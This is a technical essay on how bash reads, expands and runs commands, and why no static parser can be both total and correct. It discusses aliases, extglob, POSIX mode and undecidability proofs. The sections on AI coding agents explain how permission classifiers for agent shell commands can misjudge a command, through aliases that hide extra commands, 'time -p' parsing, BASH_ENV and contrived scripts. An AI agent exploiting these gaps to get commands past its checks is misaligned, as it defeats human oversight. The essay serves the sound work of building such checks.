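# Why bash cannot be fully parsed before it is run

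## How bash reads, expands and runs a command

Bash is a shell, a program that takes lines of text and starts other programs accordingly. It is the default shell on most large Linux distributions. People type single commands into it and store longer sequences in files called scripts. GNU's *Bash Features* (2025), the reference manual for version 5.3, describes a shell as "simply a macro processor that executes commands". A macro processor replaces pieces of text with other text. Bash does this at several moments, which explains much of what follows.

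Parsing shell code means working out which commands it contains, which words belong to each, and how the commands connect. A tool can do this for most programming languages before anything runs, but it can't always do it for bash, because a command that has already run can change how bash reads the text after it. Developers of script checkers and optimisers have had to work around this. Developers of AI coding agents must too, because the shell commands an agent proposes have to be judged before they run.

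### The loop

Bash parses one complete command and runs it before parsing the next. The main loop, in Free Software Foundation's *eval.c* (a file of bash's source code), calls `read_command` to parse a command and `execute_command` to run it, and repeats this until the input ends. A compiler for a language such as C instead parses a whole source file before any of it takes effect.

A script with a mistake in its last line makes the difference visible:

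```
echo one
echo two
fi
```

This script is invalid because its `fi` has no matching `if`. A C compiler would reject a comparable file outright, but bash prints `one` and `two` before reporting a syntax error.

Ramey (2014), bash's maintainer, explained on a mailing list that the shell reads at least one complete line and parses it into commands before running any of them. If the line opens a loop or another construct that spans several lines, bash first reads to the end of the construct, according to GNU's *Aliases*. Outside such constructs, bash therefore parses two commands together if they are on the same line, but separately if they are on different lines.

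There is a stranger consequence. Ramey, in *The Bourne-Again Shell*, explains that POSIX, the standard for Unix shells, requires a shell to consume only the input it needs for parsing a command and to leave the rest for the programs it runs. Suppose bash receives these three lines through a pipe, as its standard input:

```
read x
hello
echo "$x"
```

Which lines of a script bash treats as code depends on how bash receives the script. The command `read x` takes the next line of standard input and stores it in the variable `x`. When bash is reading the script itself from standard input, that line is the script's second line, `hello`, so bash never parses it as a command, and the script prints `hello`. If someone saves the same lines to a file and runs the file from a terminal, `read` waits for keyboard input instead, and bash then tries to run a program named `hello`.

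### One line, stage by stage

Take this line, typed into an interactive session:

```
mkdir "My Notes" && ll $dirs > list.txt
```

The current directory contains two subdirectories, `docs` and `src`. Earlier in the session the user entered `alias ll='ls -l'` and, on another line, `dirs='docs src'`. An alias is a word that bash replaces with other text while it reads input. With `&&`, bash runs the command on the right only if the one on the left succeeds.

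Bash first cuts the characters into tokens, which are either words or operators:

```
mkdir    "My Notes"    &&    ll    $dirs    >    list.txt
```

Unquoted blanks and characters such as `&` and `>` end a word. The quotation marks keep `"My Notes"` together and stay in the word for now. *Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts* (Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen, 2017) gives the example `BAR='foo'"ba"r`, which the shell treats as a single word but most languages would divide into five tokens.

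Alias replacement happens in the same step, before bash applies the grammar. Because `ll` appears where a command name can, bash looks it up in the list of aliases, finds a match, and reads on as if the line had contained `ls -l`.

The parser then assembles the tokens into a syntax tree, the structure that records which commands there are, with which words, joined how:

```
AND list (&&)
    simple command
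        word           mkdir
        word           "My Notes"     flag: contains quotes
    simple command
        word           ls
        word           -l
        word           $dirs          flag: contains a dollar sign
        redirection    output to list.txt
```

A simple command is a command name with its arguments and any variable assignments and redirections. A redirection changes where a command's input comes from or where its output goes. The tree does not contain `ll`.

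Bash's tokenising and parsing are not fully separate steps, because a word's role depends on where it appears in the command. Ramey's example is `for for in for; do for=for; done; echo $for`, a valid line that prints `for`. The word serves as a keyword, a variable name and plain text, and the tokeniser can classify each use only if the parser passes back its current position in the grammar.

Bash has handled the whole line at once up to this point, but now it handles one simple command at a time. It finishes running `mkdir` before it expands the words of `ls`.

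The next stage is expansion, the replacement of variables, patterns and substitutions in a word by their values. GNU's *Shell Expansions* fixes the order:

1. Brace expansion, which turns `a{1,2}` into `a1 a2`.
2. From left to right, tilde expansion (`~` becomes the home directory), variables, arithmetic, and command substitution, in which `$(date)` runs `date` and the output takes its place.
3. Word splitting, which cuts the results of unquoted expansions at blanks.
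4. Filename expansion, which replaces a pattern such as `*.txt` with the names of matching files.
5. Quote removal.

Quote removal is the only step that changes `"My Notes"`. Bash does not split the text at the space, because word splitting applies only to the results of expansions. `$dirs` expands to `docs src`, which word splitting then separates into two words. Neither word contains a pattern character, so filename expansion does not change them.

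Now bash carries out the redirection. It opens `list.txt`, connects the command's output to it, and drops both the `>` and the filename from the list of words, so `ls` never receives them. Then it looks up the command name, trying shell functions first, then the commands built into bash, then the directories in the variable `PATH`. Here it finds an ordinary program file each time. It creates a new process and starts the program there with the remaining words as its argument vector, the final list of strings that a program receives, with its own name first:

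```
["mkdir", "My Notes"]
["ls", "-l", "docs", "src"]        output to list.txt
```

These two lists are what the operating system gets. They contain no quotes, no dollar signs and no `&&`. (A built-in command such as `cd` also receives a list of expanded words, but bash hands the list to a function inside itself and starts no program.)

The timing of expansion can change a command's arguments. If `dirs` had held a single `*`, the pattern that matches every ordinary filename, bash would have expanded it after `mkdir` had finished. The arguments of `ls` would then have included `My Notes`, a directory that did not exist when bash parsed the line. Timing also explains why `dirs=lib ls -d $dirs` lists `docs` and `src`. Bash expands the words before it performs the assignment, so the assignment does not affect that command's arguments.

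### Words stay raw until execution

Bash's parser leaves `$dirs` in the tree above as the five characters the user typed. In Free Software Foundation's *command.h*, which defines the tree's data structures, a word consists of a string and a set of flags. One flag means "Dollar sign present" and another means some quote character is present. The tree has no node for the variable `dirs`. *Bash-Compliant PaSh* (Sabar, 2024), a thesis on a tool that speeds up shell scripts, describes these flags as hints, with the dollar flag marking a word that may need expansion.

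One can watch bash postpone the work:

```
if false; then echo ${a b}; fi
```

`${a b}` is not a legal expansion, but bash accepts it in a branch that never runs, because the parser only has to find the closing brace and bash interprets the contents only when the branch runs. To find the end of a command substitution, `$(...)`, the parser must also follow the quotes, comments and keywords inside it. Ramey writes that the function that does this "knows an uncomfortable amount of shell syntax". The parser still stores the substitution as text in the word, and bash parses that text again when it expands the word.

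Bash, zsh and mksh parse the inside of `${}` only at run time, but a shell can parse it in advance. Oils' *How to Parse Shell Like a Programming Language* (2019) describes OSH, which does this and runs many bash scripts. A tool that relies on bash's own syntax tree has to parse the inside of `${}` itself.

Bash expands variables after it parses the command, so a variable's value can't add syntax. After `x='a && b'`, the command `echo $x` prints `a && b`; bash does not treat the `&&` as an operator. Quotation marks in a value don't group words either. After `args='"My Notes"'`, the command `ls $args` passes two arguments, `"My` and `Notes"`. The quotation marks remain because bash removes only those in the original word. There would be little hope of analysing bash in advance without this limit on ordinary variables, which can change a command's arguments, and even which program it starts,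 but can't turn one simple command into two.

### The state behind the text

Besides the line itself, the two argument vectors depended on the alias `ll`, the value of `dirs`, and the variable `IFS`, which holds the characters at which bash splits words. If `IFS` had contained only a colon, `ls` would have received one argument, `docs src`. If the user had defined a function named `mkdir`, bash would have called that function instead of starting a program. The shell state is everything outside a command's text that affects its meaning: variables, aliases, functions, options, the working directory, and the files on the disk. Commands use this state and also change it, so the order in which bash reads and runs them matters.

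### Three questions in one phrase

People who ask whether a bash script can be parsed without running it may want to know its syntax tree, which programs will run and with what arguments, or what those programs will do. These questions have different answers and different obstacles.

The syntax tree depends on the text and on a small part of the shell state, chiefly aliases and a few options. GNU warns, for example, that `extglob`, an option that adds pattern forms with parentheses, changes the behaviour of the parser. A command that defines an alias or sets such an option can therefore change how later commands are parsed, so a tree built before the script runs may be wrong. Using bash's real parser does not solve this. Sabar compiled bash as a library and called `read_command` repeatedly to get a tree for every command in a script. Because this method never executes the commands, they cannot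 update the shell state that the parser uses, and Sabar lists commands that change parsing as an inherent limitation.

In practice, such scripts seem to be rare. Jeannerod and colleagues built a parser for POSIX shell, the standardised core that bash extends, and it succeeded on 99.9% of 31,521 installation scripts from the Linux distribution Debian. According to the Oils project, a parser can also handle almost all of bash statically, that is, from the text alone. But the Debian figure only covers scripts written by package maintainers, so it offers limited reassurance for a check that must withstand unusual input.

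A correct tree is not enough to determine the argument vectors. `eval "$text"` parses as a simple command with two words, but `eval` joins its arguments into a string and runs that string as a new command, so the tree shows almost nothing about what will run. `source settings.sh` runs the lines of a file whose contents do not appear in the command. In `$tool --version`, a variable holds the name of the program. The plain `$dirs` in the `ls` line above also leaves the number of arguments unknown.

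Even when the argument vectors are certain, we may not know what the programs will do. For example, `make test` contains nothing to expand. If `make` is the usual build program, its argument vector is `["make", "test"]`, and it then looks in the working directory for a file of build rules and runs the commands that file gives for `test`. Those commands depend on `make` and the file, so knowing bash does not help predict them.

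### The agent setting

In an AI coding agent, a language model proposes a command as a string, a classifier labels it allow, ask or deny, and a shell runs it if the label is allow. The classifier has the text and perhaps some knowledge of the shell state, while bash also has the actual state when it reaches each command. A classifier is sound if, under stated assumptions, it never allows a command that could do something the policy forbids. It therefore needs an answer to all three questions, or at least a safe bound on the answer, before the loop starts. A single string can also take more than one turn of the loop. An agent may pass its string to bash as an argument to the `-c` option. In *Re: forwarded weirdness report* (Wooledge, 2022), an exchange on bash's bug list, Ramey explains that bash parses a one-line argument of this kind as a single compound command before it runs any of it,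 so an alias defined and used in that line fails with "command not found". Wooledge's workaround was to replace the semicolon with a newline, which makes bash run the definition before it parses the line that uses the alias.

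## Aliases and shell options that change how later lines are parsed

Wooledge's newline also makes the difference in a script file. These three lines print `hi`:

```
shopt -s expand_aliases
alias say=echo
say hi
```

The built-in command `shopt` turns many of bash's options on (`-s`) or off (`-u`), and `expand_aliases` is the option that makes a script use aliases at all. The same three commands on one line end in `say: command not found`:

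```
shopt -s expand_aliases; alias say=echo; say hi
```

In the first version, bash goes through its read-and-execute loop three times. The alias exists by the time bash reads `say`, so the parser receives `echo hi`. In the second version, bash goes through the loop only once. It parses `say` as a simple command before the alias exists, and defining the alias afterward can't change the parse tree.

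### When an alias takes effect

The rule in GNU's manual is that bash expands aliases when it reads a command, not when it runs it. A newline therefore doesn't help inside a compound command (a loop, a conditional, a function definition), which bash reads as a whole. Suppose `expand_aliases` is already on:

```
if true; then
    alias say=echo
    say hi
fi
say hi
```

The first `say hi` fails and the second prints `hi`.

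The POSIX standard (The Open Group, 2024) requires a shell to run each complete command before it tokenises the next. A shell may delay the effect of a new alias until the current complete command has finished, but no longer. In Bash, a new alias generally takes effect only at that point.

Users have long disliked this. Litmaath (1990), in *POSIX alias expansion bugs (in bash 1.05)*, called it a design bug that a semicolon and a newline are sometimes not equivalent. Ramey had already answered, "Call that a design error, if you like", adding that the Korn shell (ksh) did the same. In October 2024, Ramey replied to another bug report about this behavior by quoting the manual.

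Functions follow from the same rule, since a function definition is itself a command that bash has to read:

```
alias say=echo
greet() { say hi; }
unalias say
greet
```

This prints `hi`. Bash replaced `say` while reading the definition, so the stored body contains `echo hi`, and a later `unalias`, which removes an alias, doesn't change it. If the alias is defined after the function, `greet` fails. To know what a function does, a checker needs the aliases that existed when bash read the definition, and those that exist when the function is called are mostly irrelevant.

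"Mostly", because command substitutions are an exception. With `expand_aliases` on, consider this line:

```
alias say=echo; say hi; echo "$(say hi)"
```

The first `say hi` on the line fails, but the same command inside `$(...)` works. According to Bash's documentation of POSIX mode (a setting that makes bash follow the POSIX standard more closely), the default mode generally doesn't expand aliases in a command substitution until the substitution runs. By then the `alias` command has taken effect.

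### What an alias can replace

Unlike the value of an ordinary variable, the value of an alias can add syntax to a command. Bash reads the replacement as if the user had typed it, operators included:

```
alias both='echo a; echo'
both b
```

Bash runs two commands here and prints `a` and `b` on separate lines.

Bash expands a word as an alias only if the word is unquoted and stands where a command name can, so `\say` and `'say'` don't trigger the alias `say`. An alias name can't contain a slash, so no alias can replace `/bin/ls`. Bash does not expand an alias again inside its own replacement, so `alias ls='ls -F'` doesn't loop forever.

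Bash normally doesn't expand aliases in arguments either, but if an alias's value ends in a blank, bash also checks the next word for an alias. The Open Group's *alias* (2024) gives a practical example, `alias nohup="nohup "`. The program `nohup` keeps another program running after the user logs out. If `ll` is an alias for `ls -l`, the command `nohup ll` would ordinarily make `nohup` look for a program called `ll`. With the extra blank, bash turns the line into `nohup ls -l`. If the second alias's value also ends in a blank, bash checks the third word too.

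An alias can even contain half of a quotation. Sabar gives an example of this kind:

```
shopt -s expand_aliases
alias my_command="echo '"
my_command hi'
```

Whether the last line is grammatical depends on a command that ran before it. The line has only one quotation mark, but the alias supplies the opening one, so bash reads `echo ' hi'` and prints the text. Without the alias, the mark in the script opens a quotation that nothing closes, and bash reports a syntax error at the end of the file.

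Of these cases, the unclosed quotation is the easiest for a checker to handle, because the parser fails visibly. But if a checker misses the alias `both`, it produces a valid tree with one command where bash will run two.

### Extended patterns

Aliases change the text that reaches the grammar. The option `extglob` changes how bash tokenises that text. It adds five forms of filename pattern, such as `@(a|b)`, which matches either alternative, and `!(a|b)`, which matches everything else. The parentheses cause the trouble, since they are normally operators. Take Sabar's example:

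```
shopt -s extglob
ls !(*.txt)
```

This lists everything in the directory whose name does not end in `.txt`. Without the first line, bash reports a syntax error at the opening parenthesis.

Putting both commands on one line fails for the same reason as with aliases. As Ramey told a user who had tried it with `bash -c`, the option is still off when the parser reaches the parenthesis. In the one-line `say` example, bash runs `shopt` and `alias` before failing on the third command, but here the parser rejects the whole line, so `shopt` never runs.

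Enabling the option inside a function that needs it is no better. Wooledge demonstrated this with bash 2.05b, a release from 2002:

```
x() { shopt -s extglob; echo *.pd@(f|qux); }
```

Bash has to parse the body of `x` to find where the function ends, so it reaches the pattern before the `shopt` in the body can run. This causes a syntax error, so `x` is never defined and cannot be called to run `shopt`. Wooledge advises putting `shopt` as close to the top of the script as possible. GNU gives a similar warning for command substitutions.

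Wooledge was answering a question about a real failure. Haeussler (2023), in *[devtools] Installation of bash 5.2.0-1 breaks devtools scripts*, had reported that build scripts for Arch Linux stopped working with bash 5.2. The scripts turned on `extglob` right before the command that seemed to need it. Wooledge wrote that such code would fail in any version, which is true of his example, but the Arch scripts had evidently worked before. GNU's *Shell Compatibility Mode* suggests why. When bash 5.2 or later is set to behave like version 5.1, it parses command substitutions as if `extglob` were on. So older versions could accept a pattern inside a substitution that newer ones reject. A checker therefore needs both the bash version and the value of `BASH_COMPAT`, which a script can set to select the older behavior.

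*man page doesn't reflect change in extglob behaviour* (Krska, 2013) documents an exception. Since version 4.1, bash temporarily turns on `extglob` for patterns after `==` and `!=` inside `[[ ]]`, its construct for tests. So `[[ $file == @(*.txt|*.md) ]]` parses whether or not the script has enabled `extglob`.

A wrong guess about `extglob` usually produces a syntax error, but not always. This line is valid both ways in a script:

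```
!(echo hi)
```

Bash parses `!(echo hi)` into different syntax trees depending on whether `extglob` is on. With `extglob` off, `!` reverses success and failure, and the parentheses make bash run `echo hi` in a copy of the shell, which prints `hi`. With `extglob` on, the whole line is a single word, a pattern that matches every filename except `echo hi`. In a directory that contains `docs` and `src`, bash expands the pattern to those two names and tries to run a program called `docs`.

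### POSIX mode

A script can enter POSIX mode with `set -o posix`, and a user can start bash in it with `--posix`. Bash also enters it when someone starts it under the name `sh`. The mode changes dozens of things, most of which have nothing to do with parsing, but several do:

- Aliases are always on, even in scripts.
- Bash doesn't treat keywords such as `if` as aliases. In its default mode it does, so an alias can replace a keyword.
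- Bash expands aliases in a command substitution when it first parses it. The line above with two copies of `say hi` would fail on both.
- In `"${x:-'}'}"`, the single quotes no longer protect the brace between them, so the expansion ends at the first closing brace instead of the second.

POSIX mode changes how bash parses `time -p ls`, which could affect a permission check. Normally `time` is a keyword, and the parse tree contains the command `ls`, marked to be timed. In POSIX mode, bash does not recognise the keyword if the next token begins with a hyphen, so the tree contains a command named `time` with the arguments `-p` and `ls`. A classifier that approves commands by name would then check `time` instead of `ls`.

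An assignment can also switch the mode. Setting the variable `POSIXLY_CORRECT` turns it on, so this script prints `hi` without mentioning `shopt` or `set`:

```
POSIXLY_CORRECT=y
alias say=echo
say hi
```

Assigning to a few special variables changes how bash parses later lines, though the variables' values don't become syntax. A checker that only looks for `shopt` and `set` will miss these assignments.

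### The right parser in the wrong state

Libbash, the library Sabar made from bash's source code, includes all of these rules. But it never runs commands, so its parser keeps the starting settings of a non-interactive shell, with aliases and `extglob` off, until the end of the file.

For the extended pattern and the half quotation, libbash reports an error. But for the three-line script at the start of this section, it returns a tree that contains `say hi`, and nothing in the tree indicates that bash would run `echo`.

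Sabar tested libbash on 473 scripts from bash's own test suite. The test parsed each script, printed the tree as a new script, parsed that, and compared the two trees. Of these scripts, 433 passed, and Sabar traced 39 of the 40 failures to bash's printing function. These results don't measure how often the parser's state was wrong. The test skipped any script libbash could not parse, treating it as invalid, so a valid script that failed to parse only because it needed `extglob` would not count as a failure. Comparing the two trees also can't reveal a missing alias if it was missing from both parses. For the later tests of the whole system, Sabar left out scripts with commands that change parsing.

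Sabar rejects running only the `alias` and `shopt` commands as a general solution for libbash, because such a command may sit inside an `if` whose condition is some other program. Libbash instead ignores all of these commands, for consistency. As future work, Sabar proposes running them only at the top level, outside conditionals and loops, where people usually put them. Morbig, the parser that Jeannerod and colleagues built for POSIX shell, already handles aliases this way, according to Debian's *morbig*.

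The proposal would probably cover most ordinary scripts, though Sabar warns that it is "by no means an easy task". Even a top-level `alias` command can depend on what happens when the script runs. To carry out `alias say="$greeting"`, the parser needs the value of a variable, and for `alias say="$(cat name.txt)"` it needs the output of another program. The line `test -f notes && alias say=echo` defines the alias only if the file `notes` exists, even though the command isn't inside an `if`.

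### What bash -n can check

Bash has its own syntax check, the `-n` option, which reads a script without running the commands. This check has the same problem as libbash.

Wooledge explained this in 2018 to a user whose script began with `shopt -s extglob` and used an extended pattern a few lines later. The script worked, but `bash -n` reported a syntax error because it never ran `shopt`. The solution was `bash -n -O extglob`, which turns the option on from the start and which Ramey had also recommended in 2007. Debian's page on an automated package check, *example-shell-script-fails-syntax-check*, still warns that `-n` can raise false alarms on bash scripts that use `extglob`.

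Checking a script with `bash -n -O extglob` can also produce the opposite error, accepting code that bash rejects when it runs the script. This happens when the script enables `extglob` and uses an extended pattern on the same line. The check uses one setting for the whole file, while a running script may change the setting partway through.

Aliases lack even this limited remedy. Adding `-O expand_aliases` turns on alias expansion, but `bash -n` still doesn't run the script's `alias` commands, so there are no aliases to expand. It reports an unclosed quotation in Sabar's example and accepts `say hi`.

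### Does this matter for a one-shot command?

Most of this may seem irrelevant to a developer whose coding agent passes each command to a new `bash -c`, which is non-interactive and so ignores aliases by default.

The objection is partly right. Under the Open Group's standard, a separately started shell does not inherit alias definitions, so the agent's shell doesn't get the aliases in a user's terminal. The standard's developers considered aliases useful mainly to people typing commands, and thought they should normally not affect scripts. Suppose the agent starts bash under the name `bash`, in a clean environment, with a single line of text. Then no aliases exist when bash parses the line, `extglob` has its default value, and a command on the line can't change how bash parses the rest of it, except for text that bash parses again later, such as the inside of `$(...)`.

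Each of those conditions can fail. The way the agent starts the shell matters most:

| How the shell runs | Aliases before the agent's command |
| --- | --- |
| `bash -c`, clean environment | off, none defined |
| `bash -c`, with `BASH_ENV` naming a file | whatever that file sets up |
| `sh -c`, where `sh` is bash | on, none defined |
| `bash -i -c` | on, including any from the user's `~/.bashrc` |
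| one interactive session for all commands | on, including any from earlier commands |
| one session that reads commands from a pipe | off until a command turns them on |

The second row is easy to overlook. According to Bash's compatibility notes, a non-interactive shell that is not in POSIX mode and not named `sh` first runs the file named by `BASH_ENV`. If this file enables aliases and defines some, they apply even to a one-line command. Other environment variables can change parsing without a file. Bash turns on the options listed in `BASHOPTS` at startup, and `POSIXLY_CORRECT` puts it in POSIX mode. A harness, the program that runs the agent's commands, can avoid these problems by clearing the variables.

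A session that stays open is harder to handle. The agent may define an alias in one command and use it ten commands later, and nothing in the later command shows that it uses an alias. A classifier that parses each command separately will use the wrong aliases. The harness could read the shell's current aliases and options before each command, which would at least give the classifier the right starting state.

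But the starting state is only enough to parse a single line, and agents often send several at once. Even in a fresh `bash -c`, the first line can turn on aliases, the second can define one, and the third can use it.

The shell matters too. Pollock, in *Alias expansion is under-specified*, asked the group that maintains POSIX to clarify what happens when an alias ends in an operator, and the discussion turned up a larger disagreement. Suppose a user has defined `say` as `echo old` and then loads this file into the current shell:

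```
alias say='echo new'
say hi
```

Bash reads the file one complete command at a time, so it prints `new hi` when aliases are enabled. The Korn shell parses the whole file first, while `say` still has its old meaning, and prints `old hi`.

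## Why no program can work out every parse in advance

A patient checker could get most of the scripts so far right by updating its own list of aliases and options as it reads. That stops working when an alias depends on the outcome of another program. Régis-Gianas and Treinen (2018), in *Parsing [S]hell*, a talk about the Morbig parser, give an example much like this one:

```
shopt -s expand_aliases
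if ./foo; then
    alias mystery=for
else
    alias mystery=
fi
mystery n in 1 2; do echo $n; done
```

Every program that finishes returns a number called its exit status, and bash treats 0 as success and anything else as failure. If `./foo` exits with status 0, bash replaces `mystery` with `for`, and the last line is a loop that prints `1` and `2`. If `./foo` exits with status 1, bash replaces `mystery` with nothing, so the line starts with a command named `n` and bash reports a syntax error at `do`.

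Parsing the last line requires knowing the exit status of `./foo`. Bash gets it by running `./foo`, which a static parser must not do. Such a parser could work out the exit status of many programs by analyzing their code, but no algorithm can do this for every program.

### Will bash ever report a syntax error?

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Pullum's *Scooping the Loop Snooper* tells the proof in rhyming verse. The proof starts by assuming that some procedure P always gives the right answer. We could then write a program Q that reads the text of a program and uses P to predict whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. Q then does the opposite, looping forever if P predicts stopping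 and stopping if P predicts looping. When Q is given its own text, whatever P predicts about Q is wrong, so P can't exist.

To apply this to bash, take any program M, write it in bash, and put a stray `fi` after it:

```
( M )
fi
```

Bash has variables, loops and conditionals, so one can write any program in it if memory is unlimited. Suppose a script contains such a program, M, in parentheses, with an unmatched `fi` on the next line. The parentheses make M run in a copy of the shell, so an `exit` inside M ends only the copy. Bash parses `fi` only after M has finished, so it reports a syntax error if M stops and never reports one if M runs forever. An algorithm that could tell, for every script, whether bash will ever report a syntax error would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

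Some real scripts rely on the shell never reaching part of their text. *Parsing 183,000 Lines of Git's Shell Source Code* (2016), a post on the Oils blog, describes a file from the version control system Git that begins as a shell script and continues in Tcl, a different language. The command `exec wish` replaces the shell with a Tcl interpreter, so the shell never parses the Tcl code. A parser that rejects this file for bad shell syntax rejects a working program.

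### Which tree does a line have?

One could reply that this question is about whether bash reaches `fi` rather than about parsing, since we know what happens if it does. A static parser only has to give the tree that a line will have if bash reaches that line.

The halting problem doesn't settle this version directly. Suppose a script runs M, then defines `mystery` as `for`, then uses it. If M stops, the last line is a loop. If M runs forever, bash never reads the last line, so no answer about it is wrong. A parser that always answers "loop" is therefore right about every such script, without any information about M.

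The proof therefore has to compare programs that stop with status 0 and programs that stop with status 1. An algorithm separates these two sets if it always finishes, answers "0" for every program that stops with status 0, and "1" for every program that stops with status 1. For all other programs, including those that never stop, it may give either answer. This requires much less than solving the halting problem, but no algorithm can do it.

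Suppose an algorithm S always finishes with a prediction of 0 or 1 for a program's exit status, and is right about every program that exits with 0 or 1. We could then write a program D that reads the text of a program, uses S to predict that program's exit status when it receives its own text as input, and exits with the other status. D and its input can be packed into a single program, so S has to handle the combination. When D receives its own text, S finishes, so D also finishes with status 0 or 1, and S must be right about it. But D exits with the status S didn't predict, so S can't exist.

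Now suppose someone has a static parser that is total and correct. "Total" means that it always finishes with a definite answer. "Correct" means that if bash reaches the line in question, the parser's answer matches what bash does there, whether that is a particular tree or a syntax error. About lines that bash never reaches, the parser may answer anything. With this parser, one could separate the two sets:

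1. Take any program M, write it in bash, and put `( M )` in place of `./foo` in the `mystery` script. This is a mechanical rewriting, and nobody has to run M.
2. Ask the parser about the script's last line.
3. If the parser answers "loop", answer "0". Otherwise answer "1".

If M stops with status 0, bash defines `mystery` as `for` before it parses the last line, because it finishes the whole `if` command first. The last line is then a loop. If M stops with status 1, the line is a syntax error. A correct parser has to report the right result in each case, and if it were also total, the procedure would always finish and would separate two sets that no algorithm can separate. So no static parser for bash is both total and correct.

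The same problem arises without a syntax error. If one branch defines `mystery` as `echo` and the other defines it as `echo a; echo`, then the last line, `mystery b`, is valid either way, but the parser has to determine whether it contains one command or two.

Running M doesn't get around the theorem, because it gives the right answer if M stops but never finishes if M doesn't, so it isn't total. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all scripts, but it doesn't make the parse of any particular script unknowable. If `./foo` is a one-line program that always succeeds, for example, anyone can see how the last line will parse.

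### A subscript with two meanings

Andy Chu, the creator of OSH, reached a similar conclusion without aliases in *Parsing Bash is Undecidable* (2016). This is a shortened version of Chu's script:

```
if [ $# -eq 0 ]; then
    declare -a array
else
    declare -A array
fi
b=1
array[X=b+2*3]=c
echo "key: ${!array[@]}  value: ${array[@]}  X: ${X:-undefined}"
```

The test checks whether the user ran the script without arguments. If so, `array` is an indexed array, whose elements have numbers. Otherwise it is an associative array, whose elements have strings as keys. The script prints one of these lines:

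```
key: 7  value: c  X: 7                      (no arguments)
key: X=b+2*3  value: c  X: undefined        (with an argument)
```

For an indexed array, bash treats the text in the brackets as arithmetic. It computes 1 + 2 × 3, assigns the result to `X` as a side effect, and stores `c` in element 7. For an associative array, the same characters are just a key, and bash never sets `X`. Chu draws a different tree for each case:

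```
indexed array                    associative array

assignment                       assignment
    element of array                 element of array
        assignment to X                  string "X=b+2*3"
            add                      string "c"
                variable b
                multiply 2, 3
    string "c"
```

Chu suggests replacing the test with arbitrary code, such as an interpreter for a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer). In the post, Chu doesn't explain what happens if that code never stops, but the proof above covers this case. If `( M )` replaces the test, status 0 leads to one tree and status 1 leads to the other.

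OSH avoids the problem by changing the language slightly. It requires quotes around literal string keys, so `array['name']` uses the string and `array[name]` uses the variable. Chu argues that this removes no functionality, because adding the quotes to any valid bash program doesn't break it.

### Does the problem affect POSIX shell?

Chu and the developers of Morbig disagree about how far the problem extends. Chu calls the array subscript "the only construct in bash that's impossible to parse up front". Bash 4.0 added associative arrays in 2009, and they aren't part of POSIX shell. In *New Terminology* (2016), Chu considers shell statically parseable apart from that extension. But `alias` is part of POSIX, and Régis-Gianas and Treinen call it a "decidability breaker". Jeannerod and colleagues say that without restrictions on `alias`, even splitting a POSIX script into tokens is undecidable.

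Much of this disagreement is about what counts as parsing. According to *Known Differences Between OSH and Other Shells*, OSH parses code first and replaces aliases afterwards, and only in simple commands, so an alias for `{` doesn't work. `mystery` could never start a loop in OSH either, because the parser reports an error when it finds `do` after what looks like an ordinary command, whatever `./foo` does. Aliases therefore don't make the original tree undecidable in OSH.

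In bash and under the POSIX standard, the shell replaces aliases before it applies the grammar. Ramey calls alias replacement "a completely lexical operation" in a message that Kealey (2023) quotes in *Having an alias and a function with the same name*. The Morbig developers are right if parsing a POSIX script means finding the commands that a POSIX shell would find.

By contrast, bash's parser stores an assignment with a subscript, such as `array[X=b+2*3]=c`, as one raw word, so it builds the same tree for indexed and associative arrays. Bash treats the two differently only when it performs the assignment. Chu's example is a parsing problem for OSH, which parses the inside of words in advance, but not for a tool that leaves words raw as bash does.

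Even so, "only" seems too strong. A script can also let M decide whether `extglob` is on:

```
if ( M ); then shopt -s extglob; else shopt -u extglob; fi
!(echo hi)
```

The last line can be either a filename pattern or a negated command, and bash's parser builds a different tree for each, even though the script has no aliases or arrays. (OSH accepts the option but ignores it when parsing.) Arithmetic can't always be parsed in advance either, even in POSIX shell. In `$((2 $op 3))`, the shell inserts the value of `op` before it interprets the expression, so the expression is a sum if `op` is `+` and a product if it is `*`.

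For a script that the shell reads from a file, the results are:

| What the tree must show | POSIX shell | Bash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commands and raw words, before alias replacement | decidable | undecidable (`extglob`) |
| Commands and raw words, after alias replacement | undecidable (aliases) | undecidable (aliases, `extglob`) |
| The inside of words as well | undecidable (arithmetic) | undecidable (subscripts, arithmetic, `extglob`) |

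Chu's view of POSIX shell holds in the first row. Bash is undecidable in all of them.

### Perl, C++ and Make

Other languages have the same difficulty. Chu cites a well-known line of Perl:

```
whatever / 25 ; # / ; die "this dies!";
```

If the function `whatever` takes no arguments, the first slash means division and everything after `#` is a comment. If it takes an argument, the text between the slashes is a search pattern, and `die` is a real command. Perl can run code while compiling a program, and that code can determine whether `whatever` takes an argument.

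*Parsing C++ is literally undecidable* explains that the same C++ statement can multiply two numbers or declare a pointer, depending on a computation with templates, which are patterns from which the compiler generates code. Veldhuizen's *C++ Templates are Turing Complete* sketches a proof that templates can perform any computation. In GNU Make, a tool for building software, a line may contain only a variable. If the variable's value is the start of a build rule, the indented line below is a shell command. Otherwise, that indented line may be an assignment.

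C++ compilers limit the depth of template computations, so in practice the computations always finish. Bash has no comparable limit on the code it runs before parsing the next line. That code can be any program, with access to files and the network.

### Are such scripts too rare to matter?

Jeffrey Kegler, who proved the result for Perl, wrote in *Perl and Parsing 11* (2011) that every known example of an unparseable Perl program was contrived and that nobody had shown a practical downside. The problem probably has little practical effect on most bash scripts that people write for their own use either, since these rarely contain an alias inside a conditional.

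But Kegler's post also mentions virus detection, which is undecidable too, and Kegler considers the limit very serious there because detection will always involve some guesswork. The difference is where the programs come from. A tool that formats code or extracts documentation mostly gets programs whose authors want it to succeed. A permission check is closer to a virus scanner, because it has to judge whatever text arrives, and a contrived script is as likely to defeat it as a natural one. Scripts like `mystery` are still rare, so few people will notice if a check refuses to approve them.

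### Finite machines and missing information

The proof assumes unlimited memory, but real computers have finite memory. On a finite machine that gets no outside input, the halting problem is decidable in principle. The machine has a limited number of states, so a program that runs long enough must return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. But a single megabyte of memory has 2^8,388,608 possible states, a number with about 2.5 million digits, so a program can run for longer than anyone could wait before it repeats a state.

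The contradiction in the proof doesn't require infinite memory. Suppose a real checker predicts the exit status of any program within a second, using at most a gigabyte. The program D that contains this checker needs only slightly more time and memory, so it finishes on an ordinary computer, and the checker is wrong about it. A checker with higher limits can be right about this D, but it will be wrong about the version of D that contains it.

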